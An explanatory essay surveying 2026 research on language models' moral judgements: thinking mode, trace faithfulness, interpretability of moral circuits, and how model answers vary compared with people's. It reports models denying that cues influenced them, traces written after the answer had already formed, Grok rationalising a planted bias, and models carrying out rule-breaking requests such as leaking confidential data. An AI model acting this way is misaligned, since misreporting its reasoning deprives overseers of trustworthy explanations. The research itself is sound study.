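Many models have a thinking mode, which makes them write a reasoning trace before answering. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, compared five models with this mode on and off (for Gemini, the lowest available setting replaced off). Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also named the ethical framework behind each verdict.

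| Model | Verdict changed | Named framework changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

If the named framework determined the verdict, we would expect the two to change together more often. However, models chose from six labels but only two verdicts, and different frameworks can support the same verdict. Across the three repetitions in a single mode, a model's label varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and its verdict on 0 to 7, so random variation could explain a good part of the difference between modes. The required format also put the verdict before the label and explanation, so in instant mode models gave no reasons before the verdict.

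Thinking averaged from 33 tokens per response for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. Claude's stable verdicts may show only that 33 tokens of thinking changed little, and we can't infer from them what a long trace would have done.

Madur does not report changes of verdict by type of scenario, but does show where the models disagreed with one another.

| Type of scenario | Number | Disputed in instant mode | Newly disputed in thinking mode |
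|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley problems | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Moral foundations | 25 | 8 | 1 |
| Reworded pairs | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Same situation, different people | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Contemporary issues | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The five models changed 25 majority verdicts. Only four of these changes were in the 79 scenarios on which all the models had agreed in instant mode, or about 1% of the verdicts there. The other 21 changes were in the 21 disputed scenarios, or about 20% of the verdicts there.

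The models also agreed somewhat more on the disputed scenarios in thinking mode, with the average number of agreeing pairs rising from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. But Madur selected these scenarios because the models disagreed on them in instant mode, and scenarios selected this way usually show less disagreement when measured again. The increase is also no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

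### What a trace can leave out

A trace is faithful if it accurately shows what produced the answer. A trace can influence the answer and still be unfaithful, for example if it leaves out a cue that also had an effect. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested one aspect of faithfulness, whether traces show when a model settles on its answer. In nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks, the model's internal activity often indicated an answer at a different point from where the answer appeared in the trace. Most often, the model had already settled on an answer internally and kept writing reasoning.

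The benchmarks did not test moral judgement, and the models had only 7 to 32 billion parameters. The internal measure may also miss some forms of commitment. Still, the finding shows how a model could write several paragraphs weighing Anna's promise against the crash after its verdict was all but certain. Writing a trace can improve accuracy even if the trace doesn't reveal when the answer formed, so *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* does not conclude that traces are useless.

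The best evidence about moral choices comes from *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models which of two groups to save from death and added short cues, such as a sentence saying that the user prefers one group. The cues shifted choices by an average of 15 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when the researchers repeated the original questions. In 17.7% of the statistically significant effects, the models became less likely to choose the group the cue favoured.

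The researchers then asked some of the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had. In 78% of the trials where a cue had significantly backfired, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected them. These trials included some from a benchmark on social bias. DeepSeek was an exception, admitting the influence in 92% of its few backfire trials on the life-saving task.

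Many of the denials could be true. Suppose a cue raises the share of choices for one group from 50% to 65%. At least 15 of every 65 choices for that group depend on the cue, but the other 50 might have been made without it. The experiment shows that some of the denials are false, but not which ones. The denials also answer a question asked after the choice, so they provide little evidence about whether a trace written before the choice would have mentioned the cue.

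The traces were sometimes more revealing. When a cue backfired, the traces often contained arguments about fairness or discrimination, which suggests that the models were resisting the cue on principle. In another condition, the prompt included three examples in which the smaller group was saved. After examples that favoured right-handed people, Grok identified the pattern in its trace and then looked for a reason why right-handed people might be more valuable. Someone who saw only the final justification could mistake it for a moral view that Grok already held.

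*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examines the opposite problem, in which reasoning in the trace influences the answer but the model does not report that influence. Researchers therefore have to test the influence directly and cannot rely on asking the model to explain its answer. They could remove the sentence about the van from a trace about Anna and let the model continue from there. If the probability of "yes" fell, the sentence was contributing to the verdict. If it stayed the same, the sentence was unnecessary, although another part of the trace might have made the same point.

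### When a model needs its trace

*MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark that evaluates moral reasoning as well as verdicts, offers a good reply to general scepticism about traces, arguing that they can contain useful information about difficult tasks that require working memory. Moral reasoning may be such a task, since a model has to identify the relevant considerations, weigh them and reach a coherent conclusion. If it cannot do this without writing down intermediate steps, the trace must contain some of the reasoning that leads to the verdict.

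This argument applies only when the model needs the trace. In Madur's experiment, thinking mode left 91% to 99% of each model's majority verdicts unchanged, so the models could usually reach the same verdict without a trace. They may be more likely to need the trace in the disputed scenarios, where about a fifth of the verdicts changed. But a changed verdict does not prove that the trace contained necessary reasoning. If a model is nearly undecided, any additional text might change its verdict, as irrelevant stories can. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a result about one kind of dilemma may not hold for another.

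Written reasons can also be tested by applying them to similar cases. In one of Madur's examples, DeepSeek in instant mode judged parents who stole food. It approved of the theft by an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days and by a working-class parent whose pay was late, citing the duty to care for one's children in both cases. It condemned a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay, saying that theft violates property rights and the duty to obey just laws.

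Taken literally, those grounds would also make the first two parents' thefts wrong. One strategy, permitting theft only in cases of need, is enough to predict all three verdicts, although DeepSeek's written reasons suggest that it used two, a duty of care in the first two cases and a rule against theft in the third.

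## Does moral judgement run through one internal pathway or several?

Much of a language model's moral judgement seems to rely on components it also uses to judge manners, prudence and taste. Researchers don't yet know whether following a rule and comparing outcomes use different components. Written reasons like DeepSeek's about the stolen food cannot answer this question, so researchers also study the models' internal workings.

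### How researchers look inside a model

A model processes text in layers. After each layer, it has a *hidden state* for every token, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. It computes the next token's probabilities from the last token's hidden state after the final layer. Within each layer, units called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. When a company publishes a model's weights, researchers can record and change all of these numbers.

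A **linear probe** is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state to predict something about the text, such as whether it describes a betrayal. If the probe works on new texts, the hidden state contains the information, but the model may not use it.

A **direction** is an arrow in the space of possible hidden states. Researchers often find one by averaging the hidden states for each of two sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. Like a probe, a direction that separates new texts shows only that the hidden states contain the relevant information.

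**Steering** adds a direction $v$ to the hidden state $h$ while the model is running, with a strength of $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If the answers change, the direction can influence them. This doesn't prove the model normally uses it, or that the researchers have named it correctly. A "loyalty" direction might change the answers because it also contains something common to all moral questions.

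**Ablation** removes a component, for example by replacing an attention head's output with its average over many texts. If removing a chosen set of heads weakens a preference much more than removing random heads does, the model was using the chosen heads. A null result is harder to interpret because other components may do the same job.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) records how active "ethics-related" neurons are while Llama reads trolley problems. It does not establish whether those neurons are responsible for Llama's verdicts, because that would require changing the neurons' activity and checking whether the verdicts change.

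### Separate directions for moral concerns

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for the moral foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in seven base models and their post-trained versions. They contrasted about 200 short scenarios for each foundation with scenarios about the other foundations or breaches of mere convention. They then checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

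All five directions separated the posts in all seven base models, so the models learn these distinctions from predicting text, before any post-training. But the separation could be slight. Every case had an AUC of at least 0.55, and an AUC of 0.55 means that a post about the foundation outranks a comparison post 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Yu and colleagues also reported only the best layer for each case, which makes the results look stronger. Posts about loyalty probably mention families and teams more often, so a direction may partly track the topic.

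Post-training changed the directions differently in each model family. It made care easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity easier to separate in Mistral 7B, but it made all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5 7B.

Steering shows that the directions can affect answers. When Yu and colleagues added a foundation's direction, the model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire rose, and when they subtracted it, the score fell. The change was nearly linear in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Post-training made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive to steering, but it made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral more responsive.

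A questionnaire score measures how strongly a model endorses a value, not how it decides a case. A direction that affects care scores could also affect loyalty scores, since *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that all its moral directions share a component. But the direction for a dilemma between two foundations overlapped 2.7 times as much with those foundations' directions as with unrelated ones (0.118 against 0.044). The directions therefore seem partly shared and partly distinct.

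### The same heads for theft and bad manners

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether models have mechanisms specific to morality. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one to three tokens, with one phrase morally better than the other, and kept 227 pairs on which five annotators largely agreed.

| Kind of pair | Example | Pairs |
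|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting or mocking a crying child | 80 |
| Other norms (prudence, etiquette, taste, evidence) | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party | 107 |
| Descriptive | A harvest after steady rain or severe drought | 40 |

The researchers gave 14 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is" to complete. They scored each phrase by subtracting the probability of 14 negative words, such as "wrong", from that of 14 positive words, such as "right". A model's preference is the better version's score minus the worse version's.

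To find which attention heads contribute to the preference, the researchers ran each model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output from the better phrase, and measured how much the answer changed. They chose ten heads in each model using an older set of moral pairs, then tested those heads on the new pairs. The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96).

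Ablation gave a similar result. The table shows how much of the preference the median model lost when the researchers removed the ten heads.

| | With "morally" | Without "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral pairs | 23% | 18% |
| Other norms | 28% | 21% |

If these heads were specific to moral judgement, removing them should have done more damage in the first row. Without the word "morally", they also accounted for the same share of the effect when something good or bad merely happened to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, as when someone followed or broke a norm. Liga and colleagues therefore describe them as part of a general evaluation circuit.

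The word "morally" also confounded another method, the sparse autoencoder, which approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. When "is morally" followed the phrase, features that had looked moral in a first search were 70% to 99% as active for descriptive phrases, such as ones about harvests, as for moral phrases. Without "morally", they were nearly inactive, even for moral phrases. A researcher who had compared only "is morally" prompts with neutral ones would have mistaken features that detect the word for features that represent a moral concept.

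The heads also illustrate why a probe cannot establish that a model uses the information the probe detects. A linear classifier could tell from the output of the ten heads which of the five standards a phrase involved 83% of the time. It did equally well with ten random heads, although those had only a fraction of the first ten's effect on the answer.

Removing the ten heads leaves 72% to 82% of the preference intact, so other components must also contribute. Some of these are also shared between moral and other judgements. A direction computed only from pairs about non-moral norms raised the evaluation of moral, normative and descriptive phrases in all 14 models. But a small part of the preference is more specific to morality. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or swapping a moral-word direction weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and weakened it less or not at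 all on other pairs.

The finding is also weaker for the format that most moral tests use. When the models chose between "Option A" and "Option B", removing the ten heads reduced the preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%, but this reduction was larger than that from every random set of heads in only six of the 14 models. In two post-trained models, the preference grew.

### Why the two results are compatible

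A model can represent loyalty and harm separately and still use the same components to turn either into a judgement of good or bad. Liga and colleagues observed both in the same models. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models picked the annotators' standard for 81% to 92% of prompts, but the ten heads worked the same way for all the standards.

Even with a shared evaluation step, a model could use several strategies. In Anna's case, a rule-following strategy might produce "this breaks a promise" and an outcome-comparing strategy "this prevents a crash", and the same heads might then convert either result into a verdict. The phrases in the experiment cannot distinguish these strategies, because mocking a crying child both breaks a rule and causes harm. Yu and colleagues' directions don't distinguish them either, because someone can care about loyalty as a rule never to betray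 a friend or as a benefit to weigh against others.

### The experiment that would test it

Neuropsychologists' standard evidence that two abilities rely on separate mechanisms is a double dissociation. If a brain injury damages one ability and spares another, the damaged ability may just be more fragile. If a different injury has the reverse effect, that explanation no longer works. Van Baar and colleagues' brain scans of trustees could show only that activity differed between strategies, but researchers can deliberately damage parts of a language model.

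To measure the effect of the promise, they would need to compare a version of Anna's case in which she promised to keep the secret with one in which she didn't, leaving the van and the crash risk unchanged. To measure the effect of the stakes, they would keep the promise and compare the late meeting with the van. The natural scale is the log-odds of "yes", $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, on which a move from 5% to 50% is as large as one from 50% to 95%. The figures below are invented.

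| | Effect of the promise | Effect of the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 3 |
| Separate pathways, rule pathway damaged | 1 | 3 |
| Separate pathways, outcome pathway damaged | 3 | 1 |
| One shared pathway damaged | 1 | 1 |

Using effects instead of the share of "yes" answers keeps researchers from mistaking a general shift towards "yes" for a change in how the model weighs the case. An intervention that causes such a shift moves every log-odds by the same amount and leaves both effects at 3. Researchers would also have to find the pathways on some dilemmas and test them on others, with different rules and no telltale words such as "promise". They would then need to compare the damage with the damage from removing random components.

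Even a clean double dissociation would not show how many strategies the model has. A single strategy that weighs the promise against the crash needs both pieces of information, and the network might compute them in different places before adding them up. If the model had two strategies, it would have to use one in some runs and the other in the rest. Damaging the outcome pathway should then not change the verdict in runs where the model follows the rule, and damaging the rule pathway should not change it in runs where the model compares outcomes.

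### How close existing studies come

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) reports a "double dissociation" in three models. Shi asked whether actions were acceptable "given the social rule" or "considering the outcomes", and found one direction that tracked this wording and another that tracked whether the correct verdict was permissive or prohibitive. This separates the wording of the question from the answer, but gives little evidence about whether the models have two ways of reaching that answer.

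In a more relevant test, Shi used ten scenarios where the rule question and the outcome question had opposite correct answers. Steering along the wording direction changed three of the ten rule verdicts and none of the ten outcome verdicts. However, the scores behind the verdicts moved by a comparable amount in both, so steering affected the outcome cases too. Shi notes that the model may have been too confident about those cases for the shift to change its answer. Removing the directions had almost no selective effect, and the wording direction did not correlate with the model's style of reasoning on neutrally worded questions.

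In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) identified attention heads that help to predict both deontological and utilitarian labels, and separate downstream units for each framework. They then blocked the signal from the shared heads to each set of units in turn. In Llama 2, 61% of responses named utilitarianism as their perspective before the intervention. This rose to 84% when they blocked the deontological units and fell to 18% when they blocked the utilitarian ones. But in Vicuna, blocking the deontological units lowered the figure from 82% to 60%.

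The choice of units also makes the Llama result less surprising. Yuan and colleagues selected units by how well they matched the model's output weights for the words "utilitarianism" and "deontology", then measured which of the two words the model wrote. The intervention may change the label without changing the verdict.

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, add a control that these studies lack. They built a Kantian and a utilitarian steering vector in the same way and scored every response for both frameworks, from 0 to 1. When they simply instructed three models to use one framework, the gap between the scores moved 0.75 to 1 point towards it. With steering, it hardly mattered which vector they used, as the resulting scores differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. The two vectors can be written as

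$$v_K = s + d \qquad v_U = s - d$$

where $s$ is what they share and $d$ is what distinguishes them. The distinguishing part made up only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. The shared part resembled a general request to apply some ethical framework.

The method can work when the targets differ more, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone did separate the responses. Steering along $d$ alone also separated the frameworks somewhat, reaching 25% to 40% of the effect of instructions before the text deteriorated. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about what steering vectors control, not evidence that models have a single moral pathway. Xu and Sun scored the reasoning in the responses, so their experiment doesn't show how steering affects verdicts.

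Sauter and Schirmer changed Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts by steering it. They computed a separate direction in the model for each of three changes to a dilemma, involving benefits, suffering and family ties. On 32 new dilemmas, subtracting a direction weakened and eventually reversed the effect of the corresponding change, and adding it strengthened the effect. But they gave more weight to dilemmas in which the change had made Llama more willing to break the rule, so all three directions may include the same general tendency to break rules. Applying each direction to the other two kinds of change would test this. If subtracting the "benefit" direction left the effect of family ties intact, and subtracting the "family" direction left the effect of benefits intact, Llama's choices would show a double dissociation. This would separate two reasons for breaking a rule, but would not separate rules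 from outcomes.

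## Do models' moral answers vary as much as people's do?

A language model's moral answers vary much less than those of a group of people. When researchers repeat a question, most models give the same verdict each time, even when people are deeply divided. But a group's answers vary partly because its members disagree, so a model that always gives the same answer might still resemble an individual member.

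### Matching every majority and missing the minority

Suppose 60 out of 100 people think Anna may warn the manager. A model that answers "yes" in every conversation agrees with the majority. If people also split 60 to 40 on fifty other dilemmas, and the model always takes the larger side, it gets a perfect score for matching majorities even though it never gives the answer that the other 40% favor.

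Comparing the whole spread of people's answers with the model's reveals the problem. One simple way to do this is to measure the gap between the share of people who answer "yes" and the share of the model's runs that do.

| Model's share of "yes" | Gap from the 60% of people | Chance of agreeing with a random person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 points | 60% |
| 60% | 0 points | 52% |
| 50% | 10 points | 50% |

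The second model reproduces the population's distribution of answers exactly, but it agrees with a random person only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. A test that counts matches with individual people's answers therefore gives a higher score to the model that never varies.

### Everyday dilemmas that divide people

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models' moral verdicts with people's on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma had an average of 32 human verdicts with written reasons. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts to make models less likely to recognise them from training. Ten models, all now fairly old, then judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

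The best single models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of 23 to 25 points. For comparison, the table shows the gaps for two very simple strategies. It assumes that dilemmas are spread evenly within each band, and each band contains a fifth of them.

| Share of people on the majority side | Gap if a model always gives the majority verdict | Gap if a model always flips a coin |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 45 points | 5 points |
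| 60–70% | 35 points | 15 points |
| 70–80% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 80–90% | 15 points | 35 points |
| 90–100% | 5 points | 45 points |
| All dilemmas | 25 points | 25 points |

Both strategies have an average gap of 25 points, about the same as the OpenAI models, so the average alone does little to distinguish them. The models came close to people where people agreed, and the gap grew as people disagreed more, reaching about 34 points for the OpenAI models in the most divided dilemmas. This pattern looks more like following the majority than flipping a coin. But a model that gave only one verdict per dilemma would have a gap of at least 40 points in those dilemmas, so these models must have given mixed answers to some of them.

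Russo and colleagues also pooled the answers of different models. The gap fell only to 22 points overall and to about 30 in the most divided dilemmas. If the models had disagreed with each other as much as people do, and on the same dilemmas, pooling should have closed most of the gap.

The models' written reasons also varied less than people's. The researchers sorted the values in these reasons into 60 categories, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The models' ten most common categories made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs, although nine categories were on both lists. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

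Some of this difference may come from style. The models were told to explain their answers concisely, while forum users wrote whatever they liked. People and models could also use the same strategy but describe it with a different range of words. The models' narrower vocabulary is therefore better evidence of what people asking for advice will read than of how the models reach their verdicts.

### Who gets the kidney?

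*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Penn State researchers, compared models with people on a harder choice. The team asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, using cases that other researchers had already put to people.

The first set had 14 pairs of patients, described by age, drinks per day and number of dependents. Nine pairs differed in one attribute and five in several. Each model answered the set 60 times, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. Across all the pairs, 17.3% of people's choices went against the human majority. The models went against their own usual choices less often, from 0.2% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

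The models mostly agreed with people in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They were less consistent about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the patient with fewer. When a pair was repeated, Claude's choice varied only if the two patients had different numbers of dependents, which they did in seven of the 14 pairs.

The second set tested trade-offs between the attributes. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. These make eight profiles and 28 possible pairs, which 289 people judged in the original study. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but they might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient whatever the other attributes were, while Llama 3.3 70B and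 Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the lighter drinker regardless of age or cancer history.

Dickerson and colleagues contrast this reliance on one attribute with people's more flexible judgement, but the contrast is weakened because the human pattern is an average. Suppose 40% of people choose the younger patient, 30% choose the lighter drinker, and 30% choose the healthier patient, or the younger one if both are equally healthy. If a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker are equally healthy, 70% choose the younger patient. If the younger patient has also had cancer, 60% choose the older one. The group appears to balance three attributes, although each person decides by a single attribute whenever the patients differ on it. This is a realistic possibility, since Banavar and Bansak's model classified about half of their participants as making political choices this way.

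A model that seems to rely on one attribute may still take the others into account, since a large enough weight on age would lead to the same choices. The only age difference in the second set was 40 years. Testing pairs aged 30 and 35 would show whether drinking and health matter when the age gap is small.

A third set used pairs that had divided people in earlier research, and the models often took the minority side. For example, they gave more weight than people did to how many years a patient would gain and less to how long the patient had waited. The models made these choices consistently, so random noise does not explain the disagreement.

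### Would a model rather flip a coin?

People can also decline to make a hard choice. Dickerson and colleagues repeated the first set with a third option, to flip a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, while the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

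Choosing the coin is different from giving varied answers. A model's answers vary as much as possible when it picks each patient in half its runs, even though each answer sounds certain. When Gemini 1.5 Pro could not see its earlier answers, it always chose the coin in two pairs, so its answers to those pairs never varied.

Some people may choose a coin flip for reasons other than doubt. In *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news article, Fetzer (2026) reports Hosseini's suggestion that people may not want to accept responsibility for the outcome. Others may firmly believe that two patients with equal claims deserve equal chances. A model that rarely chooses a coin flip could therefore be overconfident, or it could lack a principle some people hold.

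### Differences between developers' models

Models from different companies can disagree with each other much more than one model disagrees with itself. Brady's *Philosophy Bench* contains 100 scenarios in which a model acts for a user and must either break a rule to get the best outcome or keep the rule and lose that outcome. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Responses score +1 for putting the outcome first, −1 for keeping the rule and 0 for a compromise. Refusals and evasions that neither approach supports are counted separately.

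According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a deontological principle. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist and carried out requests that other models refused. That label may be misleading, because users in these scenarios often ask for the rule-breaking act, and a model that simply obeys them would look consequentialist without comparing outcomes.

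Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did the scoring. They classified each response by majority vote, without being shown the score for each category. Hiding the scores reduces one source of bias, but the judges came from three of the four companies whose models were being tested, and they may interpret responses in similar ways.

An average score also doesn't show how much a model's answers vary across scenarios. A model that compromises in all 100 scenarios and one that puts outcomes first in 50 and rules first in 50 both average zero. Even the spread across scenarios can't show whether a model would answer the same scenario differently a second time.

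Brady also tested instructions to reason from duty or from outcomes. The Decoder reports that the duty instructions shifted responses more in every model family. Opus 4.7 already refused most requests to break a principle, so it had more room to shift towards outcomes than towards duty, and a lack of room can't explain why the outcome instructions had less effect on it.

General caution might explain why the two instructions have unequal effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the easiest model to steer, refused more often after either the duty or the outcome instruction. If each instruction moved compliance by 10 points in its own direction, but any talk of ethics also lowered it by 4 points, the duty instruction would lower compliance by 14 points and the outcome instruction would raise it by only 6. Testing instructions unrelated to either framework, such as a reminder that ethics matters, would show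 how large this general effect is.

The differences between companies seem larger here than in the Reddit dilemmas, where pooling models added little disagreement. This could be because the models were newer or because the task was different. Companies train their models on which requests to refuse, so models from different companies may differ in what they do for a user but judge a stranger's behaviour in much the same way.

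### How post-training can narrow the answers

One likely cause of low variation is training on people's preferences, which rewards responses that raters prefer and penalises moving too far from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the policy that best satisfies both aims is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

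Suppose the starting model answers "yes" about Anna 60% of the time, and 60% of raters prefer "yes" to "no". The usual way of turning preferences into rewards gives "yes" a reward that is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ higher than the reward for "no". Training then raises the odds of "yes" from 1.5 to $1.5^{\,1+1/\beta}$.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of "yes" after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
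| 0.1 | 99% |

With a weak penalty, the 40% minority view almost disappears, although nobody decided that it was wrong. The calculation assumes that training reaches this ideal policy and that raters compare bare verdicts. Real raters compare whole responses and might prefer one that presents both sides. Researchers could test the prediction by giving disputed questions repeatedly to the base and post-trained versions of the same model, a comparison that Cheung and colleagues made for omission bias. A wider spread of answers from the base model would not by itself show that it represents human disagreement, because a confused model also gives varied answers.

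Training on individual decisions has a different effect. If 60% of people say "yes", a model learning to predict the next person's answer minimises its expected error, $-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$, by giving "yes" a probability $p$ of 60%. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models this way on 3,960 kidney decisions from 132 people. None of the four ever chose the coin before this training, but afterwards they chose it in a substantial share of cases. Qwen3-14B's prediction accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. All four had already been through ordinary post-training, so if that narrowed their answers, the narrowing can be at least partly reversed.

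The researchers conclude that the trained models are still undecided in the wrong cases, because over 60% of the models' coin flips fell on cases where the person had made a choice, and the models made a choice in over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. If people flipped in a random quarter of cases and a model independently flipped in a quarter, about 75% of the model's flips would fall on cases where the person had chosen, and it would miss about 75% of the person's flips, even though it flipped at exactly the right rate. To tell whether a model is undecided in the right cases, researchers would need many people to judge the same cases.

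### Can assigned identities restore the variation?

A researcher might try to make a model's answers less uniform by asking it to answer as many different people. When Russo and colleagues gave the model ages and genders that forum users had reported, the gap was 29 points. It was 27 points with ages, genders and political leanings inferred from users' other activity on Reddit. Plain prompts to OpenAI's models produced smaller gaps, of 23 to 25 points. Someone's age and gender may reveal little about how they would judge a family argument, so this result doesn't show that models ignore the identities they are given.

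Dickerson and colleagues showed models 20 of a person's kidney-allocation choices and asked them to predict the other 20. With these examples, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% to 57%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58% to 64%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 choices reached 77%, so the examples contained a usable pattern that the language models largely missed.

Assigning values worked much better than assigning demographics. For every run, Russo and colleagues drew new weights for the 60 values, based on how often people mentioned each value when discussing that topic. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8. It also fell from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas, so the method does not need people's reasons for the same cases.

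The reported gap of 5 points in the most divided dilemmas is surprisingly small, because even a model with exactly the right probability would miss an even split by about 7 points on average if it answered only 32 times. Averaging over repeated experiments could produce a smaller figure.

The added variation came from the prompts. A model prompted with 32 sets of values can give a firm answer for each, just as Rozen and colleagues' model produced human-like differences when told to adopt particular values. This shows that one model can express many moral outlooks on request, but not that it switches between them without being asked.

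### One strategy or only confident answers?

Low variation rules out one kind of mixture. Suppose a model picked one of two strategies at random for each run through the 14 kidney pairs, using each half the time. If the strategies disagreed on just one pair, minority choices would make up $0.5/14 = 3.6\%$ of the total. Llama 3.3 70B's figure was 0.2%, so it cannot have been using an even mixture of strategies that disagree about any of these pairs. It could still switch strategies when the prompt changes.

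Dickerson and colleagues varied the prompt by removing the model's earlier answers, shuffling the order of the pairs, and describing Patient B before Patient A. The table shows how many of the 14 preferences reversed.

| Model | Minority choices with a fixed prompt | No earlier answers | Pairs shuffled | Patients swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.2% | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
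| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama's answers were nearly unanimous across runs of a fixed prompt, but two of its preferences reversed when the patients swapped places. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers varied more from run to run, yet none of its preferences reversed. A model's consistency across runs is therefore a poor guide to how stable its preferences are.

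Nearly all the reversals involved dependents, which fits a single strategy that gives dependents very little weight. The two options would then be almost tied, so the order of the patients could decide the answer.

The second set of kidney choices is harder to explain in this way. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when they could see their earlier answers, but preferred the younger patient regardless of drinking when they could not. Removing the conversation may have changed how much weight they gave each attribute within one strategy, or it may have led them to decide by a different attribute. A researcher who had used only one format would have seen a steady order of priorities and had no reason to suspect that the other format would reverse it.

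## Should a model use one moral strategy or several?

A model can reasonably use several moral strategies if the facts of a case determine which one it uses. Giving different verdicts on identical requests is much harder to justify, unless the model's job is to reproduce the spread of people's answers. Most arguments for a single strategy are actually arguments against this random variation.

### Predictability and equal treatment

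The same model could tell one person in exactly Anna's position that she may warn the manager and tell another that she may not, although nothing about their situations explains the difference. If the model answers "yes" in a share $p$ of its runs, two such people get different verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$. That is 50% if the model answers "yes" half the time, and still 18% if it answers "yes" 90% of the time.

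According to *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), three rival schools of moral philosophy all rule out judging equivalent cases differently for arbitrary reasons, because deontology requires impartiality, consequentialism requires a stable ranking of outcomes, and virtue ethics requires integrity of character.

Predictability is mainly an argument for rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists advantages of clear rules: people know in advance what the model will do, can spot violations more easily, don't have to trust its good sense, and find it harder to manipulate. A model that only compares outcomes has few of these advantages, because nobody can predict its judgement without knowing how it estimates the outcomes.

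Neither argument requires a single strategy. A model could follow rules about promises and compare outcomes in triage and still treat like cases alike, as long as the same facts always led to the same strategy.

### The money pump

A more ambitious argument tries to show that some patterns of preference are irrational, whatever the preferences are about. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates it with an academic who is offered three contracts in 1955:

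- **A**: full professor, $5,000
- **B**: associate professor, $5,500
- **C**: assistant professor, $6,000

He prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth $500 to him. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for rank. He starts with A. The dean charges him $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A, so he ends up with A again after paying $60.

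If he knew about all three offers in advance, he could avoid this by stopping at C, because he would foresee that taking B leads to paying for A, which he likes less than C. But the dean can change the offers. First, the academic may pay $20 to keep A and end the meeting. If he refuses, he may swap A for B. If he refuses again, he may swap A for C. Working backwards, he would take C at the last offer, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and paying $20 to keep A. If he still prefers A at that price, he pays for a contract he could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

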